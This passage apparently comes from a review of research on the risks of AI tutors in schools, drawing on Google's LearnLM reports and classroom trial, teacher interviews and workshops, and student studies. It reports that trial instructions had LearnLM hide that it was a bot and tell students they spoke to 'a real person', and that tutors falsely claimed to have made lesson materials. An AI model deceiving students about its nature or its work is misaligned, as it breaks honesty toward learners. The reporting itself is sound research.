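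Safety training is a more plausible explanation for the results on some other pretences. The tutor claimed to have made the lesson materials at a rate of 0.61 in the first two versions, 0.44 in the third, then 0.19 and finally 0.07.

All these rates come from prompts chosen to cause trouble, with a language model judging the responses. They can be used to compare versions, but they do not show how often students would encounter the problem.

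### Tracing the risks back to their sources

Jurenka and colleagues write that their impact assessment drew on both the workshops and published research, but they do not say which risks came from which source. The published research includes a report by England's Department for Education on the views of educators and experts, so some teachers' concerns may have come from there rather than from the workshops. The best available check is to compare the risks with the participants' comments in Jurenka and colleagues' report.

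| Risk | What participants said | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Educators raised them | Workshops and literature |
| Cheating | Educators raised it | Workshops and literature |
| Loss of autonomy | Educators warned about it | Workshops and literature |
| Replacing teachers | Educators did not feel threatened | Literature |
| Emotional dependency | One university student reported a deep emotional engagement with the finished tutor | Literature |
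| Toxicity, persuasion, loss of privacy, inequality | No recorded comment | Literature |
| Pretending to be human | No recorded comment | Rules for an earlier chatbot |
| Praise for harmful questions | No recorded comment | Tests of the tutor |

Three risks on the list match worries that educators raised in the workshop, but all three were also common in published work by 2024. No risk on the list clearly came from participants alone. The policy on political neutrality probably did not come from them either, since most of the educators taught science and mathematics. The policy on lesson materials is more likely to have come from participants, because both Shiffman and the Python learners wanted a tutor that used the same materials as the student.

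The table may understate what participants contributed. Jurenka and colleagues summarise the views of 94 people in a few paragraphs, so a concern that someone wrote on a worksheet, such as privacy, may have been left out. If the team had recorded who first raised each harm, as Harvey and colleagues did in their interviews, readers could tell which harms came from participants.

Readers could easily guess wrong about where the rule against pretending to be human came from. It appears in an appendix to the report, in a list of ten principles that apply only to AI tutors. The list is under a heading about the Wizard of Oz sessions, and the main text refers to it just after describing the interviews with educators, so a reader would naturally assume that the rule came from those studies.

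But seven of the ten principles closely match rules that DeepMind had written two years earlier for a chatbot called Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 rules for Sparrow, including staying on topic, not repeating itself and not claiming to have a body or a human identity. The rule against making assumptions about the user is the same word for word. Glaese and colleagues took their rules about seeming human from a 2021 review of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, and based most of their rules about helpfulness on the mistakes of an early version of the chatbot. Weidinger co-wrote both the Sparrow paper and the LearnLM-Tutor report.

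The appendix cites no source, so the wording is the only evidence for the link. Still, it is much more likely that the team reused the Sparrow rules than that six educators and three learners came up with them independently. The participants could have offered their own reason for the rule. The learners in the workshop liked AI tutors partly because they expected less judgement from them, and a tutor that passes for human would lose that advantage.

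Participants' influence is much easier to trace in the tests of teaching quality. Jurenka and colleagues say they shortened the tutor's messages because of the complaints about walls of text. The messages averaged 298 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 423 for a version of Gemini 1.0 instructed to act as a tutor. The researchers measured whether the tutor stayed on topic because workshop participants had said this would help learners concentrate. They built a separate evaluation of quizzes because the teachers had talked so much about testing knowledge.

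Google treated these as questions of teaching, separate from safety. But a student who gives up because the explanations are too long is harmed, as is a student who believes a false statement. Looking only at the safety tests therefore misses most of the participants' influence.

Even when a concern led to a test, the tutor did not necessarily improve. Learners, educators and Shiffman all wanted a tutor that does not simply hand over answers, and the team had teaching experts rate this. The final version did worse on this than earlier ones, partly by design. The team had received complaints that the earlier versions, in trying not to give away answers, asked unnecessary questions that slowed people down and frustrated them.

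### The 2025 classroom trial

The same problem came up when Google tested a later LearnLM model in schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, published in December 2025, describes seven weeks of mathematics lessons in May and June of that year. The students were 13 to 15 years old and used Eedi, an online platform that sets multiple-choice questions. Students who answered the first question on a topic incorrectly received help.

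The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a written hint about their mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. In the supervised chats, LearnLM drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

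| Students who... | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat helped students correct mistakes much more than hints did. Supervised LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on the next topic is less certain. The researchers estimated it at 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval of −1.4 to 12.4. Because the same student could have both kinds of chat, the trial could not measure the effect of using LearnLM for months.

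The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. After the trial, tutors reviewed the other 926 and found no harmful content and five factual errors, such as a draft that gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. The researchers report an error rate of 0.1%, which is the five errors divided by all 3,617 drafts. But the review did not cover the drafts sent unchanged, so it would have missed any errors in them that tutors overlooked during lessons.

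Tutors could overlook errors more often if schools use supervised AI to save money, because a tutor with more chats has less time to read each draft. In a small simulation after the trial, tutors could handle an average of 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM and 2.3 without it.

The researchers interviewed five of the tutors, chosen at random. All five praised LearnLM's Socratic style of asking questions to lead students to the answer, and three said they had learned new ways to teach from it. But all five also said LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience. One described students who had the right answer, knew why, and just wanted to leave. The edits support this, since 44.3% of them changed the pace of the conversation, usually so that a student could move on. Another 19.5% changed the tone, for example by removing emojis that one tutor said students found fake.

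These edits connect teachers' objections to a harm more clearly than the 2024 workshops do, because each one records what LearnLM wrote, what a teacher objected to and what the teacher sent instead. However, most of the evidence about students' frustration comes from adults. The researchers did not interview students, and only 27 students answered the final survey.

The analysis of the interviews was also better suited to judging the product than to finding risks. One researcher read all the transcripts, and then the team had a Gemini model summarise them. The model's instructions included "do not over-emphasize infrequent comments". This is reasonable for summarising overall opinion, but a serious harm may come up only once. A researcher then reviewed the themes and checked every excerpt against the transcripts, which reduces the chance of losing such a comment.

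The tutoring instructions are in tension with the earlier work on pretending to be human. They gave LearnLM a human name and told it not to let students know that it was a bot. One sample reply for rude students reminded them that they were speaking to "a real person". This was partly true because a teacher checked every message. The students also knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI. Without the teacher, the same instructions would require the behaviour that Google had tried to eliminate in 2024.

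The trial report calls false information and weaker critical thinking well-known risks and cites published work for both. It does not describe teachers or students helping to decide which risks to consider. The teachers' main safety role was to catch problems in LearnLM's messages.

Google has since run a larger trial in Sierra Leone with Fab AI. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that 48 mathematics classes, with 1,763 students, either used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks or carried on as usual. The researchers estimate that giving a class the feature raised its scores by 0.258 standard deviations. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Mathematics* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026), the trial's public registration, includes a plan to document teachers' experiences with the tool. The same teachers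 taught both kinds of class, so they could compare lessons with and without it.

Google writes in *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* that progress is most powerful when it is "built with educators and communities, not just for them". That principle does not specify who decides which harms Google tests for.

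## What teachers report

Harvey and colleagues interviewed both educators and developers of educational software, so their study shows where the two groups' worries differ. Two later studies, one in the American Midwest and one in Hawai'i, look more closely at what goes wrong when AI is used in a particular class.

### Who the researchers interviewed

Harvey and colleagues first recruited educators through professional contacts and mailing lists. Too many volunteers taught science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so the researchers asked participants to suggest colleagues who would see things differently. The final 23 participants included 12 teachers, six instructional support staff, two guidance counsellors and two administrators. Eighteen worked in public or charter schools and four in private ones.

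The six providers all had research backgrounds and came mainly from a research consortium of academics and companies. Each worked on a different product with at least 10,000 active student users. Three of the products used a language model for live chat, the function closest to tutoring. The interviews took place between November 2023 and February 2024, and 27 of the 29 participants were in the United States.

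The open question differed slightly between groups, since providers talked about their own product and educators about AI in their classrooms. The interviewers then asked about five harms: cheating, false information, toxic or biased content, loss of privacy, and differences in how well students can use AI. Finally, they asked what people had done about the harms and whether they had tried anything that didn't work.

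### Three levels of harm

Harvey and colleagues sort harms by what someone would have to observe to measure them.

Technical harms are visible in the system's output. For example, if a tutor says that 3x + 5 = 20 gives x = 4, anyone who can do the algebra will see the mistake. This level includes hallucinations, toxic or biased content, and privacy violations.

Measuring a harm from interaction also requires observing what the user does. For example, a faultless essay from a chatbot becomes cheating only when a student hands it in as their own work.

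Broader harms are visible only when someone observes students, teachers, schools and the tool together. For example, if students who used to work in groups now work alone with a chatbot, the chat transcripts will not show the discussions they no longer have with each other.

The levels do not rank harms by seriousness. One obscene message to a seven-year-old could matter more than a teacher's lost afternoon.

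| Harm | Level | Who raised it unprompted | What providers did | What educators did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic or biased content, privacy violations, hallucinations | Technical | Both groups | Human moderators, automatic filters, limits on use | Checked output, taught students to question it, limited use |
| Cheating | Interaction | Both groups | Blocked requests for answers, locked AI out of tests | Talked to students, changed assignments, sometimes used AI detectors |
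| Less learning | Broader | Both groups | Tried to measure whether the tool helped | Had students criticise AI answers, limited use |
| Stunted social development | Broader | Educators only | Nothing mentioned | Limited use |
| Heavier workload | Broader | Educators only | Nothing mentioned | Nothing mentioned |
| Lost autonomy | Broader | Educators only | Nothing mentioned | Studied AI themselves |
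| Wider inequality | Broader | Educators only | Nothing mentioned | Nothing mentioned |

Seventeen of the 23 educators raised workload, at least 11 raised autonomy, seven raised social development and five raised inequality. None of the six providers raised any of these, but with so few providers, some of that could be chance. If providers were as likely as educators to mention inequality, there would still be almost a one-in-four chance that none of the six would mention it. The equivalent chance is about one in nine for social development, one in 50 for autonomy and one in 3,000 for workload. The differences between educators and providers on workload and autonomy are therefore probably real, though they may be partly due to the question asked, because the time a teacher spends comparing products is not a risk of any one product.

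Five of the six providers raised, unprompted, the need to measure whether their tool helps students learn, though they had no agreed way to do so. Harvey and colleagues therefore overstate their finding when they conclude that providers focus almost exclusively on reducing technical harms. Some providers collected user ratings, some ran small pilots, and one planned to compare students using the chatbot with students using an older version of the product. One provider complained that language models reproduce the average teaching style of the internet, even when research recommends particular wording.

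The conclusion that educators worry more about broader harms should also be read with caution, because it rests on two different measures. For the harms in the prompts, the researchers judged whether each educator's concern was higher or lower. For most of the broader harms, they knew only who brought them up. An educator who brings up workload is not necessarily more worried about it than about false information.

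### The harms that teachers felt able to handle

The 23 educators were divided over the harms in the prompts. The researchers coded 11 as more concerned about hallucinations, ten about privacy, ten about cheating and eight about toxic or biased content.

Educators who had seen a problem did not always worry more about it. Ten had noticed hallucinations, but many dealt with them by using AI only for materials they could check first, or by teaching students to check facts. Before giving an AI tool to the class, one educator found that it failed to generate content about people who were not white, and added questions so that students could discuss the bias. Another had seen negative stereotypes about Black children and chose to limit AI use in class.

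This confidence depended on the teacher being there. One educator, who already found it hard to avoid bias in her or his own teaching, could not imagine having to plan for a program's mistakes without being able to correct them. Another described students who go home, see a misconception on ChatGPT and believe it because "the computer said it". Teachers felt least able to help when they were absent, as they normally are when students use a tutor at home.

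Most educators also felt able to deal with cheating. Ten relied on their own sense of whether a student had used AI, and three used detection software. Harvey and colleagues quote an educator who investigated a student whose work a detector had scored as 98% AI-generated. The student said that she had written it in Chinese, put it through Google Translate and the writing assistant Grammarly, and had a friend correct it. The educator's colleagues wanted to remove the student from the programme. The educator then learned that people were running a 1994 dissertation through detectors and getting a score of 100%.

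Teachers' intuition may be no more accurate. The interviews could not test it, and a teacher who fails to notice cheating gets no sign of the mistake. Mistaken suspicion also does harm. *How AI Suspicions Are Undermining Student-Teacher Relationships* (Prothero, 2026) describes a report on how AI can fuel mistrust between students and teachers. Several of the educators in 2024 wanted to handle suspected cheating through their relationships with students, which is harder if suspicion damages those relationships.

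### A secret told to a chatbot

Some educators thought of privacy as keeping information from getting out, which is also its meaning in the general lists. One administrator made every outside company sign a data privacy agreement and otherwise left the problem to legislators. But according to Harvey and colleagues, the most pressing privacy worry was that a student might tell a chatbot about abuse and no adult would learn of it.

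Only two educators raised this concern, so calling it "most pressing" is a judgement about how serious it would be. One was a guidance counsellor who had never used a language model and so was not speaking from experience with chatbots.

The usual privacy protections do little about this harm and could make it worse. Three of the providers filtered out personal information, and two limited their own access to student data because they did not want to seem "creepy". If a student writes that a relative hits them, a filter may remove the relative's name but does not alert anyone, and a company that avoids looking at student data is less likely to see the message. Two providers gave educators access to chat logs, which could help if someone reads them in time.

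Harvey and colleagues discuss the worry under technical harms because it concerns privacy, but by their own definition it belongs with the broader harms. The chatbot's reply might be kind and sensible, and might even urge the student to talk to an adult. No one could tell whether harm followed without finding out whether the student did so.

The interviews do not show that every such student would otherwise have told a teacher. Some might have told nobody, and for those students a chatbot that encourages seeking help could be an improvement.

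### Four harms that only educators raised

The educators who worried about social development saw AI as the latest thing to isolate students, after phones, social media and the Covid lockdowns. One expected students who dislike group work to get their answers from AI instead. Another, who worked with young people in detention, said that students will shut out a teacher if they do not form a personal connection.

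In *ClassAid* (2026), a study of an AI system for classroom exercises, one programming instructor similarly said that students stop coming to the instructor after they ask the AI. Another wondered what students would still need teachers for if AI gave timely and accurate feedback. The educators in Google's workshops, by contrast, said that they did not feel threatened. The groups may have differed because the instructors were reacting to a proposed assistant that would answer students during the instructors' own lessons, and so would compete with them more directly than AI in general.

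Most of the work educators described to Harvey and colleagues came before students used a tool. They spent working hours and their own time finding products, checking whether these suited a class, and learning how to limit harms from tools that companies had released without consulting educators. Training was not always reliable. Education companies sponsored many of the sessions, and one educator was taking a course whose professor gave the impression that AI could not make mistakes.

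Educators lost autonomy for two opposite reasons. One could no longer use apps that students enjoyed because nobody had vetted them. Another had no clear rules and was afraid of going too far and getting into trouble. Educators also complained that companies design tools, and districts choose them, without asking teachers. The only remedy they mentioned was learning more about AI, which adds to their workload.

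The educators tied their worries about inequality to budgets. One pointed out that companies often sell tools only to whole schools or districts, so a teacher in a poor district cannot get them even if the students there are furthest behind. Another said that having the state vet a tool is expensive.

### What has changed since early 2024

The interviews took place little more than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and many more teachers now use AI. *EduZone* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of language models in schools, describes a shift from caution to growing use for planning, marking and feedback. Teachers still fear that AI will weaken students' thinking. In the interviews, 15 of the 23 educators raised the harm to learning without being asked about it. *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (Gaines, 2026) reports on an NPR/Ipsos poll in which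 a majority of teachers worried that AI makes it harder for students to learn to think for themselves.

The finding on workload has held up less well. In the same poll, many teachers said they used AI to save time. For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers in spring 2025 in a large US district that had adopted generative AI early. Several said it helped protect them from burnout. One said it had given her work-life balance and greatly reduced her stress, partly because it gave her someone to think with in an isolating job.

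Other teachers in the same district found that using AI took extra time. One gave up on prompts that needed repeated editing. Another, who used AI to write test questions about graphs, had to describe each graph to it and then heavily rewrite the questions it produced. The district's director of educational technology sent the study invitations, so people who liked AI may have been more willing to reply.

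Much of the relief came from tools that help teachers plan lessons and write messages. But someone may have to set up a tutor that talks to students, read what it told them and correct its mistakes. The interviews by Dangol and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that AI always adds to teachers' work, but much less reason to think that AI tutors reduce it.

Official approval solved one of the problems with autonomy. When the district began to promote AI, a science teacher there was relieved that she would no longer get into trouble for using it. Approval can also turn into pressure, as teachers in the Midwest predicted later in 2025.

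Teachers have only recently begun to raise concerns about AI's effect on the environment. None of the educators in the 2023–24 interviews mentioned it, and Harvey and colleagues suggest this was because they interviewed people only in wealthy, English-speaking countries. Yet a few of the American teachers in the 2025 study raised it, and one had cut back on AI after learning how much water it uses. Teachers in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* gave environmental impact as one reason why some students barely took part in AI activities or opted out. The date of the 2023–24 interviews may therefore explain better than the country why no one mentioned the environment.

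### Teachers who repair the damage

Educators told Harvey and colleagues that they could handle many of AI's mistakes. Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2026) studied what handling them involves in *When AI Breaks, Teachers Repair*. Between July and November 2025, they held eight focus groups with 26 primary and secondary school teachers in the American Midwest. Half of the teachers had more than 20 years of experience.

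Each session lasted about 90 minutes and used a web-based tool with three kinds of cards. An application card explained a type of classroom AI, including what data it takes in and whom it affects. Teachers used a case card to describe a situation where such a system had failed or might fail. They then attached value cards, such as fairness or privacy, to show what was at stake. After 40 minutes of this, the whole group discussed the cases.

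Yin and colleagues call the teachers' responses "pedagogical repair". Teachers try to restore something the software has disturbed, such as a student's understanding of what good work looks like, and rarely fix the software itself. The researchers found that this happens in three situations: when the system's measures differ from the teacher's judgement of learning, when authority and responsibility shift away from the teacher, and when the system interferes with relationships or students' growth. The kind of tool affects what goes wrong.

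| Kind of tool | What goes wrong | How teachers respond |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring and adaptive practice | The system rewards clicks, time on task and finished exercises, whether or not students understand | Make room for discussion and reflection, and give the dashboard less weight |
| Automated marking and feedback | Comments contradict the teacher, and polished work looks the same as real progress | Tell students which comments to ignore, and set tasks that show effort and revision |
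| Prediction of which students are at risk | The system labels students before the teacher knows them | Rely first on their own observations, and dispute labels with colleagues |
| Classroom monitoring | Students feel watched, and managers may use the data to judge teachers | Turn features off, and treat alerts as provisional |

Automated feedback is the clearest example. One teacher found that some of the AI's comments contradicted what the class had been told. Another had students come to them confused about whose advice to follow. A third had to go back over the feedback and explain which comments mattered and which to ignore. Even when teachers supplied detailed marking criteria, systems penalised creative answers or marked synonyms wrong. One teacher pointed out that this meant more work, because they now had to correct the AI's feedback as well as give their own.

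Teachers described students who had learned to look busy on tutoring systems. One teacher said that students work out "what makes the dashboard happy, not what makes them understand". A developer who saw only the dashboard could mistake this for success. Another teacher compared a student who was improving through hard work with one who kept up high grades by producing polished answers. The two looked the same in the system, though their learning was very different.

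The cases about prediction and monitoring are less relevant to AI tutors, although a tutor that reports to teachers could raise the same problems. One teacher said that a quiet student whom the system records as disengaged may be listening and thinking. Another noted that eye contact, which a system might count as a sign of attention, is disrespectful in some cultures. A third liked a loud classroom. Teachers also expected that administrators who had paid for a system would press them to use it, and that they would have to check what had really happened after every alert.

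Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they observed no lessons and relied on what teachers reported and anticipated. The cases about feedback and tutoring draw on the teachers' own experience with such tools, but much of what they said about monitoring is prediction. The teachers also spent 40 minutes filling in cards about what can go wrong. That exercise will produce a long list of failures, but it cannot show how often the same tools work well.

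*Adapting for AI* (2026) adds some evidence from actual use by elementary teachers whose lessons included a chatbot called ToyTalk. Repair was more literal here. Teachers sorted out microphones, switched to backups and helped students when something unexpected happened. The researchers say the teachers supplied the robustness that the system lacks. A lesson can go well because of this work, so an observer who records only that it went well will overestimate the tool.

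### Workshops in Hawai'i

Public schools in Hawai'i have to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and are adopting AI quickly. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports on four one-hour workshops held in March 2025 with 22 educators from two public elementary schools on O'ahu. One of the schools has a programme taught in Hawaiian. All but one of the educators had used AI, and 15 had used it in their teaching. About 40% had used it for tasks involving Hawaiian culture, such as translation.

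The facilitators began with a short talk about AI and its biases and asked what concerns people had. They then showed examples made with ChatGPT and Gemini: a mathematics problem, a conversation with a historical figure, and some images. After an introduction to auditing, which means testing an AI system to find harmful outputs, the educators sketched tools to help them do it.

The historical figure was Captain James Cook, the British explorer who died in Hawai'i in 1779. ChatGPT wrote that Hawaiians welcomed Cook at first, that tensions grew, and that the visit "ended tragically" with his death. It left out Cook's attempt to kidnap the ruling chief, Kalani'ōpu'u, and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. A sentence-by-sentence check might find nothing false in the account. It is harmful because it omits these facts and presents Cook's death, rather than the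 deaths of Hawaiians, as the tragedy.

The educators also gave their own examples. One said that AI told Hawaiian history from the point of view of the US government, which "came in to save the day", and left out the perspective of Queen Lili'uokalani, Hawaii's last monarch. This risk is easy to miss in a feature that teachers like. For example, Dangol and colleagues interviewed an elementary teacher who was pleased that students could use a chatbot to talk with historical figures such as Martin Luther King.

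Zhao and colleagues group the educators' concerns about culture into five kinds.

- **False information.** ChatGPT mixed up two traditional stories about the demigod Māui, one about finding the islands and one about the sun. Students have to learn such stories under state standards. AI also wrote Hawaiian phrases that no native speaker would use, or left out the 'okina, a letter that looks like an apostrophe.
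- **Shallow references.** Images of Hawai'i kept including people in hula skirts, and exercises kept mentioning pineapples.
- **Western narratives.** Accounts of the islands' history played down or denied injustices to Hawaiians.
- **Too little diversity.** AI-generated pictures of classrooms showed only Polynesian children, although many students at the participants' schools are white or of other backgrounds.
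- **A culture stuck in the past.** A "modern classroom" looked to participants like one from the 1980s, and a traditional fishing practice first appeared as an old-fashioned line drawing.

The mathematics problem shows how these differ from ordinary mistakes. Malia picks four more pineapples than Leilani, Leilani picks twice as many as Kai, and together they pick 28. Anyone who solves it will find that Kai picked 4.8 pineapples, so the problem is badly made. But a reader has to know about the role of pineapple plantations in the colonisation of Hawai'i to see why it might also offend people. Participants suggested using taro instead, a crop that is meaningful to their students.

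Most participants found the pineapple problem offensive, but some in one workshop did not think it was biased. That group also didn't recognise the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they could not have noticed that AI had drawn it wrongly. In another workshop, a Native Hawaiian educator said that many teachers who are new to the islands would use such an image "without thinking twice". Teaching in Hawai'i therefore doesn't guarantee that a teacher can spot these errors, and teachers who move there from the mainland may be less equipped to do so than some of their students.

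### Why a citation was not enough

The educators proposed three kinds of auditing tool. One would trace the sources behind an answer. Another would show which perspectives an answer includes and which it leaves out. The third would put a bright warning on a doubtful passage and let students flag bias themselves, so that they learn to question what they read.

The tool for tracing sources would need to provide more than citations. Educators in the Hawaiian-language programme would not trust an interpretation unless they knew who had written it, who that person's *kumu*, or teacher, was, and who had taught the teacher. A citation lets a reader check that a text contains what the AI attributed to it, which works well for a date or a measurement. But a Hawaiian proverb or traditional story can have several legitimate interpretations, depending on who is telling it, and there may be no correct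 version to check against.

Even a text in Hawaiian was not automatically trusted. One participant had read Hawaiian-language newspapers that described surfing as bad, and said that what a newspaper printed depended on who was in charge. An accurate citation to such a newspaper could still mislead a class about what Hawaiians believed.

The request is hard to meet because many sources are not online, and some educators did not want to put them there. Those in the Hawaiian-language programme were afraid to share their teaching materials online in case people criticised or misused them. The workshops also disagreed about who should run such a tool. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred each school to decide. The tool for showing perspectives has a different problem, since software can search for a missing viewpoint only if someone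 has thought to name it.

Zhao and colleagues combined the ideas into a design for a browser extension with a shared database of reports, but they did not test a working version in the workshops. They had meant to build one general tool for educators across Hawai'i. After the workshops, they decided that a single tool could obscure differences they had meant to respect.

The focus on culture came partly from the researchers. The workshop examples were about Hawai'i, and one design exercise asked teachers which cultural misrepresentation worried them. Participants also mentioned cheating, weaker learning and job losses, so the workshops do not establish that culture is their main concern. The results do add detail about a kind of harm that educators in Harvey and colleagues' interviews described mostly as "Eurocentric" output or stereotypes.

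### Facts that the output does not contain

In all three studies, teachers identified harms by comparing the AI's output with what they knew about a class, a curriculum or a community. The feedback was harmful because it contradicted what the teacher had said, and the story about Māui was wrong for the lesson because the class had read a different one. Teachers used this knowledge even to identify harms that Harvey and colleagues call technical. The pineapple problem is an example of biased content, which their scheme treats as measurable from the output alone, but two teachers can disagree about the same output because they know different things.

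Developers can give a tutor some of the missing facts, such as the teacher's marking criteria, the reading list and the state standards. Two of the educators in the 2023–24 interviews were already planning chatbots that would use the language of their own school and curriculum. Yin and colleagues' participants complained about systems that had criteria but applied them rigidly, and more capable models should do better.

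Other facts are harder to supply. A tutor can't learn from a document that a normally talkative student has gone quiet this week. People who hold cultural knowledge may not want a company to have it. And when members of a community disagree, a developer who enters only one answer is taking a side.

In these cases, someone who knows the students has to see what the tutor is telling them. Harvey and colleagues recommend that companies design tools so that teachers can step in, and the teachers in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* wanted to see students' AI conversations as they happened. But reading these conversations takes time and changes what students are willing to write. A teacher in the Midwest focus groups expected students to "freak out" at being monitored and compared it to Big Brother. Students who know a teacher is reading may be less likely to confide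 in the chatbot, and could then turn to an adult or tell no one.

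## What learners report and find by testing

When students use an AI tutor at home, a teacher can see what they typed only by reading the chat afterwards. Students know what they asked for, why they asked an AI instead of a person, and how it felt to need the help. Researchers have collected this knowledge through essays, workshops and interviews. A few have also had teenagers test AI systems, which produces evidence that others can check.

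### What happens when no adult is there

In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations in university courses. Where an AI tool was optional, students used it mostly around exams, and 59% of a semester's interactions took place in a single exam week. Where AI was part of the course, students often pasted in assignment questions word for word to get solutions. Yet designers had meant several of these tools to guide students with questions and hints.

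The logs do not show why students did this. *How can we learn and use AI at the same time?* (Pu, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) quotes an American high school student who, in a workshop the researchers ran, called AI a "last resort" and described being too pressured by schoolwork to avoid it. A teacher who saw only the pasted question might blame laziness. If pressure is the reason, a tutor that refuses to answer does not relieve it, and the student may open another chatbot.

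Students can also explain why they would rather not ask a teacher. In an interview for *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do* (Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima), a 13-year-old in Germany described feeling bad when a teacher comes over to help, because "you think that everybody is looking at you". The teacher is doing the right thing by coming over and has no way of knowing that it embarrasses the student. Learners in Google's workshops also said they felt less judged by an AI.

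Students also have reasons to keep quiet about how they use AI. Tes' *Students reluctant to use AI for fear of cheating accusations* (2025) covers a report by Scotland's national assessment body, in which only 55% of young people felt their school was clear about appropriate AI use. A student who doesn't know whether something is allowed takes a risk by telling an adult about it.

One response is to have students ask the questions. For *Secondary Students as Co-Researchers on Generative AI in Learning*, researchers recruited eight people aged 16 to 18 from three Scottish high schools. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Young People Co-Researchers (YPCR) project*, these co-researchers ran focus groups with 50 peers and analysed the results with the adults. Students may admit more to someone their own age, as they did in the student-led workshops in Maryland, but they may also want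 to impress their peers.

### What 49 students wrote about learning with AI

Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, analysed argumentative essays by 49 International Baccalaureate students (median age 17) at three German-speaking schools in Switzerland. The essays answered the question "Does using AI change what it means to learn?" The researchers coded each student's first draft, written without AI, for four themes chosen in advance: cognition, agency, emotion and ethics.

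| What the student wrote | Essays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the student's own effort | 48 | 98% |
| Something about agency, usually a loss of independent effort | 43 | 88% |
| Relying on AI reduces thinking | 39 | 80% |
| AI could behave in a way that supports thinking | 26 | 53% |
| Effort or recall from memory helps learning | 20 | 41% |
| AI can deepen thinking | 8 | 16% |

Some students wrote from experience, including one who "just didn't feel the need to actually engage my brain" because they believed AI would always do the task faster and better. Students who described a better kind of AI wanted it to ask critical questions, test what they remembered, explain a topic in several ways, or point out what to improve without supplying the answer.

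Emotion was the rarest theme, and the minority of students who mentioned it often had mixed feelings. One thought that AI could build confidence but also lead to "false confidence and isolation". When students raised ethics, they wrote about authorship and cheating rather than privacy.

The essay question asked about learning, which probably partly explains why all 49 students discussed thinking and few discussed feelings. Students who felt ashamed of using AI might also have left that out of an essay for school. The 53% is more striking than the 80%, because the question did not ask students what kind of AI they would like.

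The predetermined codes are another limit, because an analyst can count how often each of the four themes appears but may overlook a concern that fits none of them. The University of Edinburgh's *AI Futures for and with Young People* describes workshops in which Scottish pupils chose their own headings: representation, personalisation, labour, educational value and cost, and agency and rights. Labour and cost have no obvious place among the four Swiss themes. Favero and colleagues also do not report how many people coded the essays or how often the coders agreed.

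The 80% is also a share of essays, not of students whose thinking had become worse. Favero and colleagues call their sample illustrative and do not generalise from it. They have an interest in one of the conclusions because they are developing Maike, a chatbot that teaches by asking questions, and present it as an early example of what the students want.

The researchers use the essays to support a theory that the harms reinforce one another. According to the theory, students who hand work to AI think less, become less independent and lose confidence, and then rely on AI even more. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for the last step, greater reliance on AI, is weak. One student did write that people who are stressed and see no other option can easily start using AI. The American student's "last resort" fits that remark, but neither student blamed AI for the stress.

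### Students design tools and school rules

Pu and colleagues held a workshop where they asked 17 students aged 14 to 17 to do more than describe problems. They recruited them through mailing lists for students interested in AI or robotics and paid them with $50 gift cards. Ten attended private schools, and all but one had used generative AI.

After a presentation about the technology, the students wrote their concerns on sticky notes and sorted them into six groups: over-reliance, cheating accusations, bias, misinformation, crime and plagiarism, and AI taking over the world. They combined bias with misinformation, left out the AI takeover, and split into four teams. Each team designed an AI tool, acted it out in a three-minute skit and discussed its drawbacks with everyone. Each team then wrote a school policy, which could address a different problem.

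| Team's problem | AI tool | School policy | Drawback of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and misinformation | A browser extension that checks AI answers against trusted sources | Students may use AI to develop ideas but not as a source | Essays take longer |
| Crime and plagiarism | A tool for finding verified information, overseen by libraries and the government | Teachers must use standard criteria and spend a minimum time on feedback | Teachers may feel watched |
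| Over-reliance | A tool that adapts to each student and sets logic exercises with hints | Schools must get parents' consent for AI in class | Students whose parents refuse may miss out |
| Cheating accusations | A tool that reports students' AI use to teachers and lets them set limits | AI tools must delete student data that is no longer needed | The tools may work less well, and students may find other ways to cheat |

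The students opposed a ban because they expected to need AI at work. They also liked the idea of a tool that finds out what each person does not know and concentrates on that. They suggested that the tool give hints one at a time so that it would not do the work for them.

Two of these students' concerns add to what teachers report. The first is false accusation. The teachers Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly discussed how to deal with cheating, although one had doubted a detector's result for a student. The students, whom a teacher might accuse, pointed out that some people naturally write like AI and that detectors may be unfair to international students.

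The second is that a teacher might pass on an AI's mistake. One student would normally ask a teacher for a reliable source, but wondered what would happen if the teacher "got a bad source from the AI and didn't know either". Teachers cannot easily report this harm because they have not noticed the mistake.

Pu and colleagues write that the concerns came entirely from the students because the facilitators avoided suggesting any. But the presentation just beforehand had covered risks and ways to explore bias in AI, so bias cannot count as an unprompted concern. The researchers do not list false accusations among the presentation's topics, so the students more likely thought of those themselves.

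### How much control students want

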